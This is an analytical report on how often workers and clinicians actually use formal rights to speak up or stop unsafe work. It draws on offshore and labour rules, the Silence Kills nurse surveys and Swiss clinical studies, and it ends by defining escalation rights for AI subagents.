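# How often people use formal rights to speak up or stop work, and what this implies for AI subagents

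## What are speak-up and stop-work rights, and what counts as not using them?

Workplaces where a mistake can kill, such as hospitals, oil rigs and building sites, usually give staff a formal way to object. For example, a nurse may question a surgeon, and a deckhand may halt a crane lift. In many countries, workers may also legally refuse a job that looks likely to cause death or serious injury. The person nearest a hazard is often junior to the person running the job, and might keep quiet without some protection.

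People who have a right to speak up or stop work do not always expect to use it. *Stop-work authority*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, describes a poll of 2,600 workers in 14 countries by the RAD Group, a Texas consulting firm. Nearly all of the workers said their workplace had a policy allowing anyone to stop unsafe work, but more than 60 percent said they would not speak up or step in if they saw something unsafe. The poll recorded what workers expected to do, and their actual conduct could be better or worse. Still, the gap is wide, and measuring it properly requires defining what each right covers and what counts as not using it.

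### The rights and who grants them

A *speak-up right* is a formal assurance that any staff member may raise a safety concern, including with a superior. Employers usually grant this right, and regulation sometimes backs it. The US Energy Department's safety rule for its contractors, in the online Code of Federal Regulations, entitles workers to express safety concerns without reprisal. The contractor must arrange a prompt response, but raising a concern does not by itself stop work.

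Researchers often leave "speaking up" undefined, and the definitions they do use differ. *Defining speaking up in the healthcare system* reviewed 294 articles and found that only 43 defined the term. The review itself defines it as a health professional raising a concern with someone who has the power to address it. A definition of "safety voice" common in industrial research, quoted by Noort, Reader and Gillespie in *Speaking up to prevent harm*, is wider and includes concerns raised through informal channels and with co-workers as well as managers. A concern raised only with a co-worker who has no power to address it can therefore count as speaking up in one study but not in another.

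*Stop-work authority* is an employer's policy that any worker may halt a task they believe unsafe until the problem is fixed. Eric Bertolet, safety manager at a group of contractors in Louisiana, described the usual steps to SHRM, an association for human-resources staff. The worker stops the job and notifies their supervisor and the people affected. Together they investigate the cause. If the concern is valid, they correct the hazard, a designated person resumes the work, and management later reviews the report. If everyone agrees that the job was safe, they thank the worker and carry on.

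Stop-work programmes are voluntary for most American employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, does not require them, though it encourages them in firms that apply for its scheme for exemplary employers. Offshore oil and gas is an exception. *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), a rule from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the offshore safety regulator, made stop-work authority compulsory there. The rule in force, also in the eCFR, gives all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work or decline a task in the face of imminent danger, which includes serious harm to the environment. Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply at once. Work can resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides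 that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

Jefferson Lab's *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program*, the policy of a US physics laboratory, also uses the word "responsibility". Read literally, the word means that a worker who sees the danger and lets the job continue has failed in a duty, which is a much harsher judgment than saying the worker passed up an option.

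The *right to refuse* is a right under labour law to decline work that one reasonably believes is dangerous. Its international basis is a treaty, the International Labour Organization's *Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (1981). Under Article 13, states must protect workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a situation that they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Under Article 19, the worker reports the danger to their supervisor, and the employer cannot order anyone back while it continues. The amount of protection depends on the country, since Article 13 leaves the details to "national conditions and practice". A handbook from Malaysia's safety department, DOSH (2026), still presents Article 13 as the specific statement of employees' rights in this field.

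American law is narrow. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* lists four conditions, and a refusal must meet all of them:

- where possible, the worker has asked the employer to remove the danger, and the employer has failed to do so;
- the worker genuinely believes that the danger is imminent;
- the danger of death or serious injury is real enough that a reasonable person would see it too;
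- there is too little time to get the hazard corrected through an inspection or another regular channel.

The worker should then stay on site until the employer orders them to leave, and has 30 days to complain about any retaliation.

The legal right also covers less than a stop-work policy does, because it protects only a worker's refusal to expose himself to danger. Safety+Health points out that US law does not give the same protection to someone who stops another person's work, which Bertolet thinks any effective policy has to cover. The Energy Department's rule covers both acts. A worker may *decline* a task if he reasonably believes that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious harm to him and there is no time for normal reporting. A worker may *stop* work on discovering that any employees face imminent danger or another serious hazard, provided the stop is justifiable and follows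 the site's procedures. The wall poster that staff see, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Job safety and health* (2024), omits the condition about time and the requirement to follow procedures, so a worker who knows these rights only from the poster might think they are broader than they are.

### From noticing to changed work

For a warning to do any good, someone must notice the hazard, judge it to be a problem, and speak up or stop the job. Then someone else must take the warning in, and the work must change. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) proposes nearly the same sequence, from threat to concern to voice to listening. Because each step depends on the one before, losses compound. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of hazards would lead to changed work.

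It is often hard to judge whether something is a problem. Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues interviewed 165 staff at three hospitals in two countries for *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* (2022). Staff reported little hesitation about speaking up when a patient was in immediate and obvious danger, but many situations were less clear. One interviewee had watched a doctor insert a chest drain into a patient who seemed to be in excruciating pain, and had wondered whether to say something, but kept quiet because they had never done the procedure. Staff generally found a faulty IT system easier to raise than a colleague's conduct. They forgave lapses that looked like one-offs, and they came to accept practices that their hospital had long treated as normal.

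*Walking the Plank* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment that separately measured whether people saw a danger, felt concerned and spoke up. Participants, who thought the study was about creativity, were handed a plank with a stated maximum load of 30 kg. A research assistant then announced a plan to walk across it between two chairs. (The plank was in fact safe.) In the final version, with 75 participants, 82 percent thought that the plank could break, 68 percent reported feeling concerned, and 44 percent spoke up. Seven people spoke up while reporting no concern. The participants were strangers in a university laboratory and had not been granted any right to speak up or stop work, so the percentages should not be applied to a rig or a hospital ward. The experiment does show that people can stay silent because they see no danger or feel no concern, and not only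 because they lack courage.

The later steps can fail even when everyone speaks up. In the aviation study, Noort and colleagues coded cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that the flight crew had voiced a safety concern in all but two. Before one crash, the co-pilot remarked on the birds ahead and the captain agreed, but the crew did not react quickly enough, and 24 people died. In another, the crew understood that the engines were failing but could do nothing about the ice inside them. The transcripts show that accidents can happen without anyone keeping quiet. They don't show that speaking up is useless, because flights on which a warning worked did not crash and so are missing from the sample.

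The hearer's response also matters. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) classes listeners as effective if they act on a warning or try to make sense of it, and ineffective if they dismiss it or only pretend to engage with it. On paper, stop-work authority is much stronger than a speak-up right at this point. A speak-up right takes the worker only as far as the third link, and the rest is up to the listener. Under the offshore rule the listener has to comply, so the work stops at once, at least until the person with ultimate authority decides to restart it.

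### Uses and occasions

An *occasion* is a situation in which a person saw something that the right was meant for. The *use rate* is the share of occasions on which that person spoke up or stopped the work:

use rate = uses ÷ occasions

Employers can easily count the top of this fraction, because formal stops are recorded on a form, but hardly anyone can count the bottom. A count of stops alone can therefore make the worse site look better. Suppose workers at one refinery saw 400 situations that called for a stop last year and stopped 40 jobs, while workers at another saw 12 and stopped 10. The first refinery had four times as many stops, but its use rate was 10 percent, compared with 83 percent at the second. Its workers saw 360 hazards and let them pass, compared with two at the second.

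Bertolet told both SHRM and Safety+Health that frequent stops point to a larger problem at the site. He may well be right, but few stops could mean either that a site is safe or that its workers don't stop unsafe work.

Even with good data, the use rate depends on who is counted in the denominator. In the plank experiment, 33 of 75 participants spoke up, which is 44 percent. But only 51 of the 75 were concerned, and 26 of those spoke up, which is 51 percent. The second figure is the actual use rate, because people who saw no problem had no occasion to speak up. It is also harder to measure, because an observer can hear people speak up but has to ask whether they were concerned. Self-reports can also be wrong. When the researchers compared questionnaires with their observations, 19 percent of participants had misreported whether they spoke up.

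### Five ways of not using the right

A log of formal stops has the same entry, namely none, for at least five different events.

The worker may not have noticed the hazard, or may have looked at it and seen nothing wrong. Of the 42 people who said nothing about the plank, 17 reported no concern. Those 17 needed to understand the hazard, and encouraging them to be brave would not have helped.

*Silence*, in the strict sense, is noticing a concern and choosing not to voice it, which describes the other 25. The two groups are less distinct than they appear from the numbers. The hospital worker who watched the chest drain go in was worried but not confident in that worry, and one researcher might classify this as silence where another would see no occasion to speak up.

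A worker may also raise a concern privately. For example, a fitter tells a workmate to clip on his harness, the workmate does it, and nobody files a report. *Making soft intelligence hard*, which appears to draw on the same 165 hospital interviews, found that staff were anxious about having to turn a suspicion into hard evidence and afraid of getting caught up in official procedures. Some of their concerns never reached formal channels. A private conversation may fix the hazard or may be mere gossip, so it shouldn't automatically count as a success or a failure.

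A hint is weaker still. *The sounds of safety silence* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) uses the term "muted" safety voice for the middle ground between speech and silence. In one type, oblique voice, the speaker reveals a negative opinion of the hazard without naming a risk or asking anyone to stop. In one cockpit transcript, from a jet that crashed because it was flying at an unsafe altitude, the first officer remarked, "I hate the altitude jumping around", and the captain, busy looking for the ground, did not acknowledge it. The paper counts such remarks as safety voice, but a count limited to clear challenges to the captain would leave this one out.

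Finally, the worker may avoid the task and leave it to someone else. OSHA's advice to a worker facing a hazard includes asking for other work, which is sensible for that worker. But if the supervisor then gives the task to a more willing colleague, that colleague faces the same hazard.

### The same terms for AI agents

Developers now run AI agents in teams that have a chain of command. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task and hands the parts to other agents. A *subagent* takes its task from an orchestrator and reports back to it. The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for and answers to. *Escalation* means passing a concern or a decision to someone with more authority, here mostly from a subagent to an orchestrator or a human principal. An *escalation right* is a written permission or instruction that lets an agent escalate and pause while it waits, so it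 closely resembles the speak-up right and stop-work authority. Its use rate has the same denominator problem, because a log of escalations doesn't record how often a subagent came across something worth escalating.

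## What did the Silence Kills surveys of nurses and physicians find?

The Silence Kills surveys are three American studies of whether hospital staff confront colleagues whose conduct worries them. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN), a professional body for nurses in intensive care and similar units, jointly sponsored all three with VitalSmarts, a training company that later became Crucial Learning. The headline figures for the share of staff who speak up are about 10 percent in 2005, between 21 and 31 percent in 2010 (depending on the concern), and 32 percent in 2026.

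The figures are low in every survey. It is much less clear that they are rising, though the sponsors say they are. None of them is a use rate as defined above, because the researchers mostly asked staff about colleagues who worried them rather than about particular occasions.

### Doubts about competence in 2005

AACN commissioned the original study, *Silence Kills* (Maxfield, Grenny and colleagues, 2005), to explore communication problems that may contribute to medical errors. The researchers surveyed about 1,700 staff at 13 US hospitals, including 1,143 nurses and 106 physicians, and identified seven kinds of concern that staff often leave undiscussed: broken rules, mistakes, lack of support, incompetence, poor teamwork, disrespect and micromanagement. Silence is more serious for some of these than others, since a mistake can kill a patient, while a nurse who puts up with a micromanaging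 boss has not obviously let anyone down.

On competence, the gap between having a concern and voicing it was very wide:

| Who had the concern | About whom | Had a concern | Had told that colleague in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses and other clinical staff | A peer | 53% | 12% |
| Nurses and other clinical staff | A physician | 34% | under 1% |
| Physicians | A nurse or other clinical worker | 81% | 8% |
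| Physicians | Another physician | 68% | under 1% |

Rank probably explains some of this reluctance, since a nurse who doubts a physician is challenging someone with more status. But it can't explain all of it, because physicians were just as reluctant with one another. Few physicians had been frank with the nurses they worried about either, even though the physician usually had more status.

The physicians' figures are much less reliable than the nurses' because they come from only 106 people. Under 1 percent of 106 is at most one person, and a sample that small is not enough to distinguish a true rate of zero from a true rate of 4 or 5 percent.

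If the 12 percent is a share of all the nurses and clinical staff, then 23 percent of those with a concern about a peer (12 of every 53) had told that peer. If it is a share only of those with a concern, the rate is 12 percent. For concerns about physicians, the denominator hardly matters, because the rate is less than 3 percent either way.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

The Association of periOperative Registered Nurses (AORN), which represents operating-room nurses, joined as a sponsor of the next survey. For *The Silent Treatment*, Maxfield, Grenny, Lavandero and colleagues (2010) emailed members of both associations a link that sent each respondent to one of two questionnaires.

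One questionnaire collected stories, and 2,383 nurses completed it. The researchers first asked about four safety tools: two surgical checklists, a standard script for handing over patients, and software that warns of drug interactions. About 85 percent of the nurses said one of these tools had at least once flagged a problem that the team might otherwise have missed. But 58 percent had been in a situation where it was unsafe to speak up about a problem or where they could not get others to listen, and 17 percent were in that situation at least a few times a month.

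The 58 percent combines nurses who kept quiet with nurses who spoke up without effect, so it is not a rate of silence. Many of the stories are plainly about nurses who spoke up. One nurse said that nearly every day surgeons ordered antibiotics to which the checklist showed the patient was allergic. The nurses then had to phone the surgeon, the anaesthetist and sometimes the pharmacist before anyone listened. In another case, staff noticed before an operation that the consent form and the scheduled surgery named different sides of the body. They tried to stop the surgeon, who insisted that the form was wrong and operated on the wrong side. Neither the supervisor nor the anaesthetist backed them up. The staff had already spoken up, so encouraging the nurses to be braver would not have helped the patient.

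The stories show how warnings fail but not how often, because the researchers asked specifically for incidents in which it was hard to speak up or hard to get others to act. Respondents described 608 incidents and rated each on whether it was part of a continuing pattern, whether it affected all areas of their work, and whether it was beyond their control. Only 8 percent, or about 50 stories, met all three conditions, and these are the worst cases rather than typical of work on the ward. Three quarters of them involved confronting a physician, and two thirds involved standing up to a group.

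### What nurses told the colleague

The other questionnaire had 4,235 respondents, including 832 nurse managers. It covered three of the seven concerns from 2005. "Dangerous shortcuts" included not washing hands for long enough and failing to check a patient's armband. The researchers asked how respondents had dealt with the person whose shortcuts, incompetence or disrespect did the most damage.

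| | Dangerous shortcuts | Incompetence | Disrespect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses who work with such people | 84% | 82% | 85% |
| Nurses who told the person their full concerns | 31% | 21% | 24% |
| Nurses who spoke to the person but held something back | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| Nurses who told their manager about the person | 41% | 48% | 49% |
| Nurse managers who spoke up to the person | 41% | 28% | 35% |

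About a quarter of the nurses said that shortcuts had harmed patients, and 19 percent said that incompetence had. Even so, some nurses who saw such problems did not fully raise them with the person responsible.

Still, the headline figures understate how many nurses spoke up. Including those who said only part of what they thought, 48 percent had spoken to the colleague about shortcuts, 32 percent about incompetence and 40 percent about disrespect. A partly voiced concern still counts as speaking up, though it may well fail, as the first officer's remark about the jumping altitude did.

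Relias Media's *Silence kills if no one is willing to speak up*, a news item that cites the study's executive summary, made the problem look even worse by misreporting how many nurses had shared their concerns. It gave the share as 17 percent for shortcuts, 11 percent for incompetence and 16 percent for disrespect. In the full report, these are the percentages who spoke but held something back, so they leave out every nurse who was completely frank.

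The nurses who told their manager about an incompetent colleague (48 percent) had spoken up under the healthcare definition in the previous section, even if they never confronted the colleague, because a manager usually has the power to address a concern. Going to the manager may even have been wiser, since a nurse is badly placed to tell a surgeon that he lacks skill, and the surgeon is unlikely to improve on hearing it.

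The published percentages do not show how many nurses told both the colleague and the manager, so the share who told neither can only be given as a range. On shortcuts, 48 percent had said something to the colleague and 41 percent had told the manager. If no nurse did both, 11 percent told neither. If everyone who told the manager had also spoken to the colleague, 52 percent told neither. The range is 20 to 52 percent for incompetence and 11 to 51 percent for disrespect.

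### Whether telling a manager helped

Nurses went to managers more often than they spoke fully to the colleague involved, but the researchers concluded that managers were not a reliable path for resolving these concerns. They based this mainly on the managers' own answers. Of the managers, 41 percent had spoken up to the person whose shortcuts worried them most, 28 percent to the person whose incompetence did, and 35 percent to the person whose disrespect did the most damage.

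These rates are low for people whose job includes correcting staff. A manager doesn't need a special assurance to challenge a subordinate's handwashing. If most managers avoid the conversation anyway, formal permission alone probably won't get nurses to have it.

But the managers were describing the colleague who worried *them* most, not how they handled nurses' complaints. A manager might avoid raising their own concerns with a colleague but still deal promptly with a nurse's complaint. The direct evidence that complaints achieved nothing comes from the nurses' stories. In one, a heart surgeon putting a line into a patient's artery refused the sterile gown, mask, hat and drape that the unit's checklist required. The nurse offered them again, but the surgeon carried on. The nurse later told the unit manager, who did nothing.

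Other stories in the same report ended well. After a nurse complained, an operating-room manager stopped staff from opening sterile supplies in one room and carrying them across the hall to another. A charge nurse listened to a worry about staffing, and the assignments changed. The researchers asked for these stories separately, from nurses who had spoken up successfully, so the proportion of good to bad endings doesn't show how often telling a manager works. The survey contains no count of how often it worked or failed.

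### The 2026 survey

The latest study, *Silence Kills 2.0*, appeared in the *American Journal of Critical Care* and used data from 2025. AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026), the sponsor's press release, reports a sample of more than 3,500 clinicians and healthcare administrators. The researchers studied the same seven concerns as in 2005 and added an eighth, perceived bias in the workplace.

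According to the release, 32 percent of respondents said they speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful, compared with 10 percent "who answered similarly" in 2005. Forty percent saw rules broken at least weekly, and 22 percent saw mistakes in patient care that often. Of those who saw rules broken, 47 percent confronted the person and fully expressed their concerns, as did 53 percent of those who saw mistakes.

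A slight majority said they spoke up completely about mistakes, the concern closest to what a speak-up right is for. The overall figure, 32 percent, is much lower because it includes other kinds of concern. Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection Control (2026), a trade magazine, reported that respondents were less likely to confront colleagues over incompetence, lack of support, disrespect, poor teamwork, bias and micromanagement. If the 32 percent is a simple average over all eight concerns, these six must average about 26 percent.

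Dixon-Woods and colleagues heard much the same in their hospital interviews. Two people can check whether a dose is wrong, but calling a colleague incompetent is a judgment about the person, which hardly anyone takes well.

The sponsors' own accounts are less careful. In *On Purpose*, a conference speech, AACN president Marsh (2026) gave the same 32 percent but put the sample at over 5,000 clinicians. *Strengthen Healthcare Performance*, a Crucial Learning marketing page, inverted the figure and said that nearly 7 in 10 caregivers "reported remaining silent in critical moments". If the questions resembled those of 2010, the remaining 68 percent would include people who told the colleague part of their concern or went straight to a manager, so it would be wrong to call them all silent.

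### Has speaking up tripled?

The comparison that shows a rise from 10 to 32 percent over two decades has several weaknesses. A real rise of that size would be excellent news, and it would matter for the wider question because it would mean that hospitals have found ways to get people to speak up.

The 10 percent figure could refer to staff who felt able to raise these concerns or to staff who actually raised them. The 2005 report describes about 10 percent of staff as confident in their ability to raise the concerns, and elsewhere states that fewer than one in ten raised them in full. AACN's release does not specify which it means. The phrase "speak up" suggests conduct, but the release also describes the questions as being about "willingness and ability" and the improvement as one in "willingness", and people who are willing to speak up do not always do so. *The Silent Treatment* adds to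 the ambiguity by giving the 2005 rate as 10 to 12 percent of nurses who "spoke up". These figures are most likely all roundings of the same low rate of actually speaking up, but the release does not confirm this.

The samples also differ a great deal. In 2005, the researchers drew nurses at random from the 13 participating hospitals, and many worked on general medical and surgical wards. In 2010, the respondents were members of two professional associations who chose to click a link in an email, and 87 percent of them worked in operating rooms, intensive care and other demanding units. The 2026 sample includes administrators as well as clinicians, and the listing for a conference session on the study, AACN's *Silence Kills 2.0*, describes the sample as nurses, providers and leaders from a variety of health systems.

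In 2010 the researchers tried to deal with this by comparing their new respondents only with the 2005 nurses who had worked in critical care and surgery. Levels of concern and patient harm were similar, but the share who spoke up had risen from 10–12 percent to 21–31 percent. The researchers took this as real progress and suggested that hospitals' growing attention to safety culture might be responsible. This comparison is the best evidence of improvement in the series because it holds the type of ward roughly constant.

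The comparison between 2005 and 2026 does not hold the type of person constant. A nurse who pays dues to a professional body and volunteers for its survey on speaking up is probably more outspoken than their colleagues, and would have been in 2005 too. The three figures for 2010 average about 25 percent speaking up. By that measure, about two thirds of the rise between 2005 and 2026 had already happened by 2010, and the researchers switched from staff picked at random to volunteers in that same period. A change of sample would produce this pattern even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

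The later part of the trend is more encouraging, and there may well have been some improvement between 2010 and 2026. The closest match between those two surveys is dangerous shortcuts in 2010 (31 percent) and broken rules in 2026 (47 percent), since the original study counted shortcuts as a kind of broken rule. Including administrators in 2026 might have raised the figure, because managers tend to speak up more. But managers reached only 41 percent in 2010, so even a sample made up entirely of similar people would have fallen short of 47. The two questions aren't identical, though, and a broken rule is often less serious and easier to mention than a dangerous shortcut. The tripling is harder to interpret because different groups answered the surveys, and any citation of it should mention this.

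### The sponsors and the claims about outcomes

The people who ran these surveys had an interest in the results. All four researchers on the 2010 study worked for a sponsor, according to the biographies in *The Silent Treatment* (2011), their summary of the study in the magazine PSQH. Two were at the training company VitalSmarts, one was AACN's director of communications and one was the chief executive of AORN. Joseph Grenny, a cofounder of VitalSmarts, helped write the 2005 and 2010 reports and co-led the 2026 research. AACN owns the journal that published the 2026 study.

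Crucial Learning sells a course on difficult conversations in healthcare and offers the 2026 study on the same page. It also offers *4 Crucial Conversations for Adopting AI In Healthcare*, a free series of lessons based on the study, whose sign-up form invites people to discuss bringing the paid course to their organisation. That doesn't make the numbers false, but the sponsors gain when silence looks common and harmful, and they tend to present the results that way. For example, they lead with the share who were completely frank rather than the share who said anything at all.

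The interest matters most for the claims about consequences. In 2010, the researchers asked nurses how many of six "sources of influence" were present in their hospital. These came from VitalSmarts' own model of how to change behaviour and ranged from personal motivation and skill to support from colleagues and rewards from the organisation. Nurses who reported more sources also reported fewer problems and less harm. The number of sources had a correlation (*r*) of −0.36 with concerns about incompetence but only −0.11 with harm from shortcuts, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Squaring −0.11 shows that the number of sources and harm from shortcuts shared only about 1 percent of their variation.

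Even the larger correlations are weak evidence of cause. Each nurse rated both the hospital's support and the harm to its patients in one sitting, and a nurse who is fed up with the hospital is likely to rate both badly. Consistent with this, the relationship almost disappears with a measure that depends less on mood. Magnet recognition, an accreditation for hospitals with excellent nursing, had a correlation of zero with harm from shortcuts and −0.03 with harm from incompetence, neither statistically significant. The researchers acknowledged that these links were weaker and less consistent, but still concluded in PSQH that approaches like the VitalSmarts model were the most predictive of success.

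The 2026 claims have the same weakness. AACN reported that people who speak up fully see better patient safety and clinical outcomes, and are significantly less likely to be thinking of leaving within six months. It also reported that 89 percent of the most candid tenth of teams were more proactive in looking for ways to improve care, compared with 32 percent of teams lower down. Grenny drew a causal conclusion, promising that leaders who build candid cultures "will reap significant short- and long-term improvement".

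Speaking up may lead to better outcomes, but it is equally plausible that people speak up more on wards that already run well, where the staff trust one another and nobody is exhausted. Comparing the most candid teams with much less candid ones will also produce a larger contrast than comparing typical teams would. A questionnaire filled in once can't show that speaking up causes the better outcomes. To show that, researchers would have to increase speaking up on some wards but not others, then compare the harm documented in patients' records.

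### Confronting a colleague and using a right

All three surveys rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour. Such accounts were unreliable even in the plank experiment, where participants had only one event to recall. The nurses were summarising months or years of dealings with a colleague. Some will have remembered a hint as a frank talk, and others may have forgotten a dozen small corrections because none felt like a confrontation.

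Asking people to sum up a whole working relationship also hides how often they spoke up. Suppose a nurse sees a colleague skip handwashing 50 times and tells him her full concerns once. She counts as having shared her full concerns, although she said nothing the other 49 times. Another nurse says "hands, please" all 50 times but never tells the colleague that his habits are dangerous. She could easily be counted among those who held something back, even though her patients are much safer. By the definition in the previous section, the first nurse has a use rate of 2 percent and the second has one of 100 percent, so the survey would rank them in the wrong order.

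The percentages also combine hospitals with very different rules, so they cannot show how often people use a right they hold. One nurse in the 2010 study wrote about a surgeon who refused to use the full sterile barrier while inserting a central line, a tube into a large vein, and ridiculed the nurse over it. "Hospital does not allow RN to stop procedure", the nurse explained, and the surgeon went ahead without the barrier. Another nurse looked at the tissue a surgeon had just removed and said it contained no appendix. The surgeon looked, agreed, and told everyone that this was why anyone in the room could speak at any time, then went back in for the appendix.

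## Do independent studies of clinicians confirm the picture?

Studies by researchers who weren't selling a course also find that many clinicians keep concerns to themselves, but they find much more speaking up than the Silence Kills surveys did. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Silence Kills counted full and frank talks with the colleague, while another study counted any concern raised in the past month.

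### Speaking up and staying silent in the same month

*Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation* (Niederhauser and Schwappach, 2022) reports a survey of staff at five Swiss rehabilitation clinics. Of the 1,494 people invited, 471 answered. In the four weeks before the survey, 81 percent of respondents had a specific concern about patient safety and 83 percent brought one up. But 41 percent decided at least once not to bring up a concern, and 23 percent stayed silent when they had information that might have prevented an incident.

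These percentages count people, and the same person can be in both groups. A nurse who raises four concerns and withholds a fifth has a use rate of 80 percent, but she is counted in both the 83 percent who spoke up and the 41 percent who held back.

A simple model shows how strongly such figures depend on the number of concerns. Suppose each clinician has a 75 percent chance of voicing any given concern, regardless of what happened the last time. A clinician with *n* concerns in a month then has a 1 − 0.25ⁿ chance of speaking up at least once and a 1 − 0.75ⁿ chance of staying silent at least once.

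| Concerns in the month | Spoke up at least once | Stayed silent at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 98% | 58% |
| 6 | over 99% | 82% |

Everyone in this table is equally outspoken. The people in the bottom row just see more that worries them, so they have more chances both to speak up and to keep quiet.

The Swiss answers fit this pattern. Staff who often cared for patients needing acute medical treatment had more concerns than their colleagues, raised them more often and also stayed silent more often. A clinic that tracked only the share of staff who had ever stayed silent would conclude that its acute-care staff were more timid than their colleagues.

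The same thing happens between countries. Kim, Nishino and colleagues (2024), in *What inhibits “speaking up” for patient safety among healthcare workers?*, gave a version of the questionnaire to 474 staff at a hospital in Malaysia, which they chose partly because deference to authority is strong there. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (more than ten times in four weeks), withholding averaged 2.2 in Malaysia and about 1.5 in the Swiss clinics, but speaking up was also more frequent in Malaysia, at 3.4 compared with about 2.2. The Malaysian staff also reported many more concerns, so their higher withholding score doesn't by itself show that they were a more silent workforce.

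The Swiss questionnaire recorded frequencies in bands, such as "3–5 times", so it allows a rough estimate of the use rate. If we take the middle of each band and count "more than ten" as 12, the staff raised concerns about 1,370 times and held them back about 500 times, a use rate of about 73 percent. Using the least and most favourable ends of the bands instead, with 15 as the ceiling for the top one, gives a range of 62 to 83 percent. The middle estimate for confronting a colleague who had broken a safety rule is 67 percent.

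Even this range is too narrow, because the answers are inconsistent. Sixty-eight percent of staff said they had observed an error that could have harmed a patient if nobody caught it, but 80 percent said they had addressed such an error. After allowing for blank answers, at least 46 people reported addressing an error without reporting that they had seen one. Some may have addressed an error they had only heard about. Others probably gave the answer they thought a good clinician should give, in which case the true use rate is lower than 73 percent.

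The response rate was also only 32 percent, and Niederhauser and Schwappach had no data on the people who did not respond. They note that good or bad experiences of speaking up may have affected who took part, which could bias the result in either direction.

### What oncology staff said they would do

Surveys that ask about an imaginary case put everyone in the same situation, which surveys of past behaviour can't do. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, Schwappach and Gehring (2014) gave four short written cases to 1,013 nurses, doctors and other staff in Swiss cancer care. In each case, a colleague made a mistake and someone had to step in at once to protect the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to speak up.

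The researchers varied three details in each case: whether the person at fault was a nurse or a doctor (or junior or senior, depending on the case), whether the patient was watching, and whether the mistake was a first lapse or one that staff had already discussed. This made eight versions of each case and 32 in all. Participants got one version of each case at random, so we can attribute a difference between versions to the details rather than to who read them.

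| Mistake | Would speak up, average | Range across the eight versions | Danger to the patient (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to check a prescription | 89% | 74–96% | 5.7 |
| Not disinfecting hands | 68% | 45–81% | 5.7 |
| Breaking a safety rule when preparing medication | 90% | 82–94% | 5.8 |
| Breaking a safety rule in a lumbar puncture | 79% | 59–92% | 5.6 |

Staff thought that unwashed hands were as dangerous as an unchecked prescription, but far fewer would have spoken up about the hands, so perceived danger can't explain that difference. Perceived danger did matter within a single case. People were more willing to challenge a senior physician over a wrong prescription when the drug was vincristine, a high-risk cancer drug, and each extra point on the danger scale went with a slightly higher likelihood of speaking up.

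Social details also affected whether participants spoke up. They were less willing to challenge the prescription in front of several colleagues, and less willing to mention hand disinfection to a physician than to a nurse, or while the patient was paying attention. A senior doctor doing the lumbar puncture was harder to challenge than a junior one. Participants were less likely to point out a skipped double check if staff had already raised it with the nurses, but repetition made no difference in the lumbar puncture case. Whether the mistake was an innocent lapse or negligence also made no difference, which is surprising because confronting a careless colleague sounds much more awkward.

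Each of these effects was between 0.2 and 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. They may be underestimates, because the analysis also adjusted for how uncomfortable each participant would feel. A senior doctor or a watching patient probably discourages people largely by making them uncomfortable.

Across all the cases, 81 percent said they would speak up. This standard was generous, because the question allowed for gestures as well as words and the researchers counted any rating above the midpoint. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (Lainidi, Jendeby and colleagues, 2023) reports a much lower figure from a study by Kesselheim and colleagues of 233 trainee paediatricians at two American children's hospitals. Only 20 percent expected to speak up to a senior physician about unprofessional behaviour, even if they saw a high risk of harm to the patient.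 Most of those trainees had already been trained to speak up. Both figures measure intention, but the first is mostly about slips in procedure and the second is about a superior's conduct.

### Watching people challenge a superior

People may be braver when they have time to consider a written case than they would be at the bedside. Schwappach and Gehring acknowledge that they did not know whether their participants' answers matched their actual behaviour. A simulation can come closer to actual behaviour by using a *planted problem*, a known fault put into a test task to see whether anyone raises it. Because the researchers create the faults, they know exactly how many chances participants had to speak up.

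In one such simulation, reported in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, 13 consultant obstetricians each led a team through a scenario while following a script. Each script included five errors of judgment or lapses in professional behaviour, for a total of 65. The other 26 participants, who included trainee doctors, midwives and nurses, did not know about the script. The junior members of the team did challenge the obstetrician, but mostly indirectly. Judging by the title, one reason may be that a woman in labour can hear an argument about whether her doctor is making a mistake.

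*Facing hierarchy* put eight trainee obstetricians in a scenario where their supervisor made a wrong decision that endangered both mother and foetus. Sometimes the trainees merely reported the clinical facts, and sometimes they assembled the facts to sway the supervisor. Eight people are too few for a meaningful percentage, but the study shows a range of responses between obeying and objecting.

Whether such behaviour counts as a challenge depends on the scoring. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) used a strict standard. Respiratory therapy and paramedic students helped a senior physician, played by an actor, put a breathing tube into a mannequin. The physician kept trying as the situation became dangerous for the patient. A student passed only by challenging him directly, for example by saying that the procedure was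 unsafe or that he had to stop. The researchers counted a question or a suggestion as a failure because they considered these easier to make and to dismiss. Other simulations have used a five-point scale that runs from saying nothing to challenging repeatedly, with credit for the steps between.

Under the strict rule, most of the obstetric teams' challenges would probably count as obedience. That seems too harsh if the obstetrician would have taken the hint, but a superior can miss or ignore a hint. The best test of an indirect challenge is whether the superior changes course, which can't be tested when the superior is played by an actor told to carry on regardless.

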